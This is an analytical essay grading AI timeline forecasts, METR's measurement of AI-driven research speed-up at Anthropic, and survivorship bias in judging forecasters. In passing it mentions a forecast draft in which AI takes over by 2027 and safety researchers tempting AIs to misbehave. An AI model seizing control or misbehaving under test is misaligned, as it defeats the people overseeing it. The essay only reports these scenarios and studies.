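Anthropic's figures come from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026). The company extrapolates recent usage fees to a full year, so one strong month raises the figure substantially. Actual revenue for the September quarter implies about $68 billion a year, still well above the scenario's number. The last row is a large miss in the other direction. Three working weeks is 120 hours, while METR's figure is 27 hours at 50% reliability and must be shorter at 80%.

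The scenario also gets some undeserved credit. The team described how companies train models to follow a written specification, and later pointed out that companies were already doing this when the scenario was published.

### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

The other forecast that people most often compare with what has happened since comes from *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a 165-page essay by a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude. Computing power for training the best models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms added about as much again. A third gain came from fixing obvious handicaps, for example by giving chatbots tools. He expected the same total growth from 2023 to 2027 as in the four years before, enough for another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to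 going from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler.

| Claim | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outpace college graduates | 2025 or 2026 | Largely true where tests exist |
| The world invests about $500 billion a year in AI | About 2026 | Met |
| Largest training cluster uses about 1 gigawatt | About 2026 | Nearly met |
| A big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI | Mid-2026 | Missed |
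| Models can do an AI researcher's job | 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Open |

For the third row, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates a capacity of 946 megawatts for the largest site operating in September, though a company might not use a whole site to train one model.

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast missed by less than it appears. He started from OpenAI's yearly revenue rate of $2 billion in February 2024 and assumed it would double every six months. That trend reaches $10 billion in April 2025 and $100 billion in December 2026, but he rounded these dates to "late 2024/early 2025" and mid-2026. On the unrounded trend, the leading company should have had revenue of about $85 billion a year at the end of October, and Anthropic was at $81 billion. That is remarkably close for such a crude method, but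 the leader is now Anthropic rather than OpenAI, and we could pick it only afterwards.

His central quantity is much harder to check. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, and nobody can measure algorithmic progress directly. Estimates made in 2025 for the yearly gain from algorithms ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude. Over four years, the low estimate gives a sixfold gain and the high one a 1,600-fold gain, and he could call either consistent with his trend. He also called the 2027 claim "strikingly plausible" without giving a probability, so it can't be given a proper score even after the date has passed.

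His forecast about competition was less accurate. He expected companies' secret algorithms to leave openly available models behind, but in late 2026 the best open models, mostly Chinese, trailed by only some months.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Neither table includes a test of the most important claim, that AI will soon speed up AI research itself. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. The 2027 takeoff in *AI 2027* depends on a similar feedback loop.

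The best outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, without payment from Anthropic. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

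The central measurement was a combined benchmark score, which had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower estimate, METR suggested that either Anthropic's older models were better than their recorded scores, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

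According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It thought other causes mattered more in late 2025. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

A 1.7-fold gain in overall progress requires a larger gain in software progress, because part of progress comes from buying more computers. Aschenbrenner estimates that computing power and better software each supplied half of past progress. If that is right and AI speeds up only the software half, software progress has to be 2.4 times as fast to raise the total to 1.7 (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). The *AI 2027* scenario had put the software speed-up at 1.9 by the end of 2026, so on this measure the real speed-up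 is ahead of the scenario's. It is still far below the tenfold speed-up that Aschenbrenner's next step needs.

An unusual weakness of the evidence is that outsiders cannot see most of it. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says that much of the evidence could be read in more than one way. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

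### Out in 2025, back in 2026

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) follows about a dozen forecasters who have published more than one date. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 nearly everyone moved them later, including Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland, the Metaculus community and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. From January to April 2026, every forecaster who revised their date moved it earlier again.

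This may be herd behavior, but changing one's mind twice isn't a fault in itself. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 40% chance by 2030, and a new model is due next month. If a strong model would raise that to 55%, a weak one would lower it to 25%, and both are equally likely, the average is 40% and the forecast is consistent. If a weak model would instead leave it at 40%, the average is 47.5%, and the forecaster should move there now. FutureSearch's writer admitted to roughly knowing the direction of the next revision, which by this rule is a reason to revise at once.

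A median date can also move later even if the forecaster's view of the yearly odds hasn't changed. Someone who gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in any given year will always have a median about six and a half years ahead, so the date moves one year later for every year it doesn't arrive. This effect is too small to explain Lifland's change in 2025, when his median for nearly full automation of programming moved from 2030 to early 2032 in about eight months, even though the second date was for a slightly easier milestone. In December 2025 the team attributed its later dates mainly to a new forecasting model, in which AI speeds up research less before programming is fully automated.

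In April 2026 the team moved its forecasts for the same milestone earlier, Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the reasons. Most were new data, such as faster growth in METR's time horizons, which led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also lowered the time horizon he thought full automation would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That is about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate, so his impression of one new model accounts for around a third of his total shift of about a year and a half.

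The biggest revision came five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Such a researcher is an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would follow before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the first milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's report had led many other people to revise their forecasts too.

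Under their own model, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, so a large revision was justified. Their method of revising is easier to criticize. They kept the model that had just failed, discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027 from the rest. This treats a noisy estimate almost as a fact. If the true speed-up is nearer the 1.4 that METR found across all developers, much of the shift disappears.

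Lifland and his colleagues also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it seems, because several use Anthropic's data and one relies on its staff's reports of their own productivity. METR (2026) had concluded in May that an Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Lifland and his colleagues acknowledged that such reports may be too optimistic and that they had written the post in a hurry.

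They do more than follow the news, because they publish their reasons and their model, and most forecasters do neither. But after eighteen months of revisions, their forecast was back at the year in their scenario's title. Anyone planning around their dates would have felt less urgency in late 2025 and much more in late 2026.

### Milestones met, claim still open

A skeptic can accept every hit in these tables and still reject the conclusion, because a milestone is evidence for a forecast only to the extent that people who doubt the forecast did not expect it. Suppose someone gives *AI 2027* a 20% chance of being broadly right about superintelligence. If revenue above $55 billion was 90% likely in that case and 60% likely otherwise, hitting it raises the 20% only to 27%. If it was 90% likely in that case and 10% likely otherwise, the chance rises to 69%. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary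 but important technology, as Narayanan does, can also expect fast growth in revenue and computing power, so most of the hits are weak evidence, as in the first example.

Kurzweil chose the Turing test as his measure of human-level AI because he thought a machine would need the full range of human intelligence to pass. Language models that pass short versions still make mistakes that no competent adult would make, so even if he wins his bet with Kapor, people will go on arguing about whether machines have reached human level.

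The research speed-up is a better test, because skeptics would not have expected it so soon. Yet it too is compatible with both stories. Let *S* be the quality of AI software and *R* the amount of research effort:

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R* × *S*^(−*β*)

Here *c* is a constant, and *β* measures how much harder each further improvement is to find. Once AIs do most of the research, *R* grows in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *S*^(1−*β*). If *β* is 0.5, the growth rate doubles every time *S* quadruples, and there is an intelligence explosion. If *β* is 1.5, the growth rate halves each time, and the boom fades. But when AI first becomes useful to researchers, *R* jumps and progress speeds up whatever *β* is, so both believers and skeptics should expect a 1.7-fold speed-up in 2026.

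Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. That is modest evidence for a low *β*, though the supporting data are largely hidden. A second assessment in late 2027 would be more informative than any of the milestones so far, because the forecasts that Lifland and his colleagues published in November imply a speed-up many times larger by then, while skeptics who think the boom will fade should expect the speed-up to have leveled off.

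## Correcting a reputation for survivorship bias

People take Kokotajlo's forecast of superintelligence seriously partly because an earlier forecast of his turned out well. This is a sensible way to decide whom to listen to, but it is prone to survivorship bias. Famous forecasters would have good records even if nobody had any skill, and we can calculate the size of this effect in a simple case.

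### A crowd without skill

Suppose 1,000 unskilled forecasters each make three bold predictions, and each prediction has a 10% chance of coming true. The chance of getting exactly two right is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, so about 27 of them will do so. Now add 20 skilled forecasters whose bold predictions come true half the time.

| Hits out of three | Unskilled people | Skilled people | Chance that someone with this record is skilled |
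|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 729 | 2.5 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 243 | 7.5 | 3% |
| 2 | 27 | 7.5 | 22% |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 71% |

Fewer than 3% of unskilled forecasters get two or more of three bold predictions right. But they outnumber skilled forecasters 50 to 1, so someone with two hits is still probably unskilled. That person's next bold prediction has about a 19% chance of coming true, compared with the 67% their record alone would suggest.

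A short formula covers any record:

odds of skill = (skilled people ÷ unskilled people) × 5^hits × (5/9)^misses

A skilled forecaster is right 50% of the time and an unskilled one 10%, so a correct forecast multiplies the odds that a forecaster is skilled by 5, and a wrong one multiplies them by 5/9. The starting odds depend on who else was forecasting, and they change the result a great deal.

| Unskilled people in the crowd | Chance of skill after two hits | Chance of skill after three hits |
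|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 20% |

The forecaster's record is the same in every row, so nobody can interpret it without knowing how many people made predictions. That number is usually missing, because people rarely publicize their failed predictions. The percentages would stay the same if the number of skilled forecasters grew in proportion to the total, but a subject that suddenly becomes popular probably attracts more newcomers than experts.

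Forgetting a forecaster's misses further inflates their apparent skill. If the public remembers two hits and forgets one miss, the chance that the forecaster is skilled appears to be 33% instead of 22%. If the two hits came from ten predictions, the chance is actually below 0.5%.

Paul, an octopus in a German aquarium, picked the winner of eight matches in a row at the 2010 soccer World Cup. The chance of doing that by flipping coins is one in 256, but *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* points out that millions of people also made predictions about the tournament. If a million people flipped coins, about 3,900 of them would get all eight matches right.

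People don't make this correction naturally. In experiments that Chicago Booth describes, participants who had guessed random events correctly tended to credit their own skill and believed they could help others repeat their success. Knowing that examples were selected doesn't help much either. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people a set of successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then asked them to bet on a new company. The examples swayed the bets even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased.

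### Why poor forecasters call the most surprises

The model assumes that skilled and unskilled people make the same number of bold predictions, but poor forecasters probably make more. Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can therefore be a sign of bad judgment. They supported this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional forecasters.

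For example, suppose an economic figure follows a bell curve around its usual level, with a standard deviation of 1. Before each forecast, everyone sees a clue equal to the true figure plus random noise with the same standard deviation. On average, half of the clue's distance from the usual level is noise, so a careful forecaster halves that distance. An overreactor forecasts the clue itself. An outcome counts as extreme if it is more than 2 above the usual level, which happens about 2.3% of the time.

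| | Careful forecaster | Overreactor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of extreme outcomes predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Share of extreme predictions that came true | 61% | 18% |
| Average squared error over all forecasts | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a signal often do. The overreactor predicts ten times as many of the extreme events but is the worse forecaster by a factor of two. A magazine that looks for the person who predicted the last surprise will therefore nearly always find an overreactor. Fang gives the same explanation for overreactors' success with extreme outcomes in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*.

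*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reported that, in the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of economists' interest rate and inflation forecasts, the analyst who correctly called the most unusual outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts were off by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to predict a jump in inflation, and credited a visit to a California factory that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Warwick Business School, where Denrell works, says the study covered three years of quarterly forecasts.

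The investing site Daily Speculations published a hostile review of the study. The study covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005, and it counted a forecast as bold if it was more than 20% away from the average forecast. The reviewer thought the correlation of 0.53 between calling extremes and average error was partly automatic, since anyone who strays far from the consensus will have both surprising hits and large errors. That is true, but it is Denrell and Fang's point, and readers who know only about the hits need the warning. The short period is a more serious problem, because three years probably contained only a few separate surprises, and one analyst's six hits could have come from one or two of them.

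Other data fit the same explanation. Halperin and Mazlish studied averages of economic forecasts from 89 countries, some dating back to 1989, and found that unusually high forecasts tended to be too high and unusually low ones too low, regardless of how far ahead the forecasts were made.

Denrell limits his conclusion to fields where luck plays a large part, such as investing, where an unskilled person can get rich. It doesn't apply to the Olympic 100 meters, which a slow runner will never win by chance. Forecasting does involve skill, which Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, described as a stable trait after studying two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. People who have forecast accurately therefore tend to keep doing so. These forecasters' records are informative because they cover many questions, most of them undramatic.

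### The forecaster's dilemma

Newspapers usually ask who was right only after something dramatic has happened. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed that scoring forecasts only after such events rewards people who always predict disaster. This practice can also punish people who did their jobs properly. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015.

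Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible forecaster knows about a third of what makes the outcomes vary. A second forecaster always forecasts zero. A third, the extremist, always adds 2.5 to the best forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
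| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst of the three when every outcome is scored, but wins when only the highest outcomes are scored, despite knowing nothing that the best forecaster doesn't. The same thing happened with real data. Four statistical models forecast American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011, and the one that forecast growth best over the whole period lost its lead in the weakest tenth of quarters. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models even seemed better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter, which makes no sense.

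Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes the incentive to predict a financial crisis every year. While the economy does well, nobody checks the prediction, so being wrong does the forecaster no harm. When a crisis finally comes, the same prediction brings interviews, contracts and book sales.

His remedy is to sort the record by forecast instead of by outcome, which amounts to checking calibration. That means starting with everyone's forecasts of a crisis, not with the crises themselves. Sorting by outcome makes even perfectly calibrated forecasts look biased. If a shop sells none of an item one day, every sensible forecast was too high, because nobody forecasts negative sales.

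Lerch and colleagues tested another remedy for people who care mainly about extremes. Forecasters state the probability of an extreme outcome every time, and every forecast is scored, whether or not an extreme follows, with more weight on those probabilities. This ranks the best forecaster first again, with a penalty of 0.018 against the extremist's 0.575. However, the weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad, and when extreme events are very rare, weighted scores can favor whoever gives such events the lowest probability. Lerch and colleagues concluded that scoring every case is arguably the only real remedy.

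They also found that the dilemma disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the best forecasts are then close even in extreme cases. Scoring only the extremes is therefore less misleading for solar module prices, say, than for financial crises.

### Sixty-eight stock-market forecasters

*How accurate are market forecasters* summarizes a 2017 study that made some progress toward scoring every case. The study rescored the predictions of 68 well-known stock-market forecasters whom the CXO Advisory Group had ranked in 2013, giving more weight to specific predictions and accounting for how far ahead they looked. Most did about as well as chance. The best scored 78.7%, and 11 of the 68 scored above 60%, but 18 scored below 40%, two of them near 17%.

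Whether the top scores show skill depends on how many predictions each person made. If all 68 had flipped a coin for 20 predictions each, about nine would have scored above 60%. With 100 predictions each, about one would have. A coin flip is also an easy baseline to beat, because the market rises more often than it falls, so someone who always said "up" would usually have scored above 50%.

The researchers suspected some survivorship bias, which they could not measure, because the list left out forecasters who had failed and quit. But 18 people with scores below 40% were still prominent enough to be included, so bad predictions evidently don't end a career very quickly. In 2008, stock strategists overestimated the year-end level of the S&P 500 by 64.3%, according to the analyst Nir Kaissar, so a permanent pessimist would have looked very accurate that year.

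### Which trends and which doubts people remember

Trends go through a similar selection. Suppose 100 quantities are growing exponentially, and each has a 10% chance every year of slowing for good. After ten years, about 35 have not slowed. A writer who collects examples then will find 35 straight lines on a logarithmic chart and may conclude that such trends hardly ever stop, even though each has only a 35% chance of lasting another decade.

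The example assumes that all trends are equally likely to end, and they probably aren't. If half had a 2% chance of ending each year and half had a 20% chance, nearly nine out of ten survivors after ten years would be from the 2% group. A long record would then be evidence that a trend will last, though weaker than it looks on the chart.

Forecasters also have to choose which trend to extend, and several usually fit the past. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's grading quotes Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's earlier forecast of advanced AI, which combined several trends. Her figures for how much companies would spend on training and how much computing a dollar would buy were close. She put improvement in algorithms at 30% a year, mainly because of one paper about an old image-recognition program, but the actual rate was about 200%. Over four years, the first rate gives about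 a threefold gain and the second an 81-fold gain. Her method will therefore seem good or bad depending on whether people remember only the spending forecast or only the one for algorithms.

Survivorship bias makes skeptics look less accurate than they were, the reverse of its effect on forecasters. Popular collections of foolish predictions quote experts who dismissed the telephone, the computer and the Beatles. Denrell thinks the doubts about Elvis and the Beatles were probably sensible given the evidence at the time, and that people dug them up only because both became famous. Suppose critics doubt 100 new products and five succeed. The collection will include the five mistaken doubts and omit the 95 correct ones, although the critics were right 95% of the time.

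Some of the best-known quotations aren't genuine. Nobody has found a record of IBM's Thomas Watson saying that the world needed about five computers. Charles Duell, who ran the US patent office in 1899, supposedly said that everything that could be invented had been, but the line seems to come from a joke in the British magazine *Punch*. The skeptics whose failures are well documented, such as Stoll and Metcalfe, are also a selected group. Terry Gou's dismissal of 3D printing in 2013 was about as blunt as Stoll's column and much more accurate, but far fewer people quote it.

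### AI forecasting before and after 2022

Until about 2012, writers on AI mostly told its forecasting history through failed promises, such as those of Simon and Minsky. That history left out predictions that came true, such as Kurzweil's about chess. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have focused mainly on successful predictions.

The most famous hit is a blog post from August 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which tells a story about the next five years of AI, with each year following from the one before. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, sums up the result with "He got it all right", then immediately lists exceptions. Alexander was introducing a scenario that he and Kokotajlo had written together. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) calls the predictions "frighteningly accurate", though Collier describes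 herself as a moderate by instinct.

AI has improved faster since 2022 than nearly anyone expected, which makes this period an extreme outcome of the kind Lerch and colleagues studied. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Mostly only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18. Todd says he underestimated it too.

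His comparison covers whole groups of forecasters instead of selected successes, so it is good evidence that bullish forecasters were more accurate in this period. It can't show that they would have been more accurate in a period of slow progress. In the 2022 tournament, the group that did better on AI did worse on climate technology.

Some bullish forecasts also failed, but they get less attention. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected human-level AI by now, though he thinks far more people were wrong in the other direction. He also named Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, among the people who were most right, because Legg was already predicting in the 2000s that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. That forecast may prove correct, but it is not yet due.

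### Marking the 2021 essay in full

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a LessWrong post, is the most systematic grading of the essay so far and covers its claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 35 claims, of which 19 were right, 9 partly right or ambiguous and 7 wrong. (The post's printed totals differ slightly.) The share of correct claims fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as we would expect when each year's predictions build on those for the year before.

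One person scored the predictions in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after talking to Lifland. Other readers disagreed with some of the verdicts. The scorer ranked the prediction that no substantially bigger models would appear in 2024 among the most impressive, but Collier counted it as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. The scorer also thought Kokotajlo was wrong to predict that the hype would fade in 2024, but one reader thought he was completely right.

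The claims for 2025 and 2026 have now come due too. These are the 11 that are clearest to mark.

| Claim | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: companies let models work longer before answering instead of making them bigger | Reasoning models became standard | Right |
| 2025: safety researchers tempt AIs to misbehave, with confusing results | They did, and argued about the results | Right |
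| 2025: AI matches experts at the board game Diplomacy | It did in 2022, against people who did not know it was an AI | Partly right |
| 2025: a popular LessWrong post turns out to be mostly AI-written | Collier and Kokotajlo knew of none | Wrong |
| 2026: AI assistants do useful work | They do | Right |
| 2026: hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | More than a billion people use AI | Right, but too low |
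| 2026: AI has not sped up world economic growth | No clear rise so far | Right |
| 2026: a new chip shortage follows a glut of factories | The old shortage never ended | Partly right |
| 2026: chatbots talk about their feelings despite some companies' efforts | Some discuss the question openly | Partly right |
| 2026: assistants learn by playing video games and play along with users | Companies trained them on mathematics, code and web research | Wrong |
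| 2026: the internet splits into four zones of propaganda | It did not | Wrong |

With the earlier marks, the total is 24 right, 12 partly right and 10 wrong out of 46, so about half the claims were fully correct. That is far from getting everything right, but it is impressive for a story about the next five years. Kurzweil's best independent score for his 2009 predictions was 42%, although that included "weakly true" answers and he was predicting ten years ahead. The LessWrong marker compared Kokotajlo with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who scored much lower but was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

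In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) found that the essay's technical forecasts held up while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. For example, Kokotajlo mentioned "Harris' election" in passing, but Donald Trump won in 2024. He also expected AI propaganda to transform politics, and told Collier that he had basically missed on this, though he is still unsure how large the effect is. He overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories as well.

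### How many people tried

Kokotajlo anticipated criticism of this kind. In *What 2026 Looks Like* he challenged anyone who held his errors against him to produce an equally detailed forecast that they had written in 2021. This is a fair answer to critics who made no such forecast, but it doesn't remove the selection problem, because people whose detailed forecasts failed have no reason to show them.

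Kokotajlo wrote the essay for a workshop on stories of this type, so the other participants' stories would be the natural comparison, but neither Collier nor the LessWrong grader compared the essay with them. It probably had few rivals, since Kokotajlo knew of no other story that was as detailed and more plausible. He complained that Paul Christiano's stories gave no dates or numbers.

The more people who wrote comparable essays, the more likely it is that at least one was accurate by luck. If each author had a 1% chance of writing an essay this accurate by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 5% with five authors and 63% with 100. Luck is therefore a poor explanation if there were only a few authors. But the count should arguably include equally detailed essays on other subjects, such as cryptocurrency or virtual reality, because readers only go back to forecasts about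 technologies that took off.

A defender of Kokotajlo can reply that the octopus comparison is unfair, since he made dozens of detailed claims instead of one bold call. Many correct details are much stronger evidence than one correct call, if they are independent. Suppose someone with real insight gets half of such claims right and an ordinary well-informed writer gets 30%. If all 46 of his claims were independent, getting 24 right would favor insight by about 130 to 1.

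But many of the claims are not independent. Once language models become popular chatbots, the hype, the revenue and the arguments about whether chatbots understand anything largely follow. The essay contains perhaps eight separate guesses. It was right about four (paying chatbot users, very expensive models that earned back their cost, longer reasoning and working assistants) and wrong about four (propaganda, the divided internet, chip factories and games). With the same 50% and 30% hit rates, four out of eight favors insight by only 2 to 1.

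The answer depends on how surprising the four correct guesses were in 2021. If an ordinary writer had only a 10% chance of getting each guess right, as in the crowd of 1,000, the evidence rises to about 60 to 1. Superforecasters in 2022 gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that followed, which supports the higher figure. But the small group of people already following language models closely in 2021 may have found the essay much less surprising. Kokotajlo says he reasoned about the obvious next steps for existing technology and was partly lucky to get the exact years right.

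The evidence for insight is therefore moderate, and most of it concerns what language models would be able to do next. It doesn't automatically apply to his other claims. Nardo argues that AI's future now depends more on politics, economics and culture, where this record is poor.

The published essay also covers only part of the forecast. In a later note, Kokotajlo explained that he stopped at 2026 because his unfinished draft for 2027 already had AI taking over, with the singularity following by 2029. He added that many readers had called the story plausible without noticing where it led. The boldest part of the 2021 forecast is still unresolved, and leaving it out of the score would repeat the error of counting only what has come true.

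He still holds roughly that view. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year and gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, Ege Erdil, gives about 20%. The result will favor Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1 if such an AI exists by then, and Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't.
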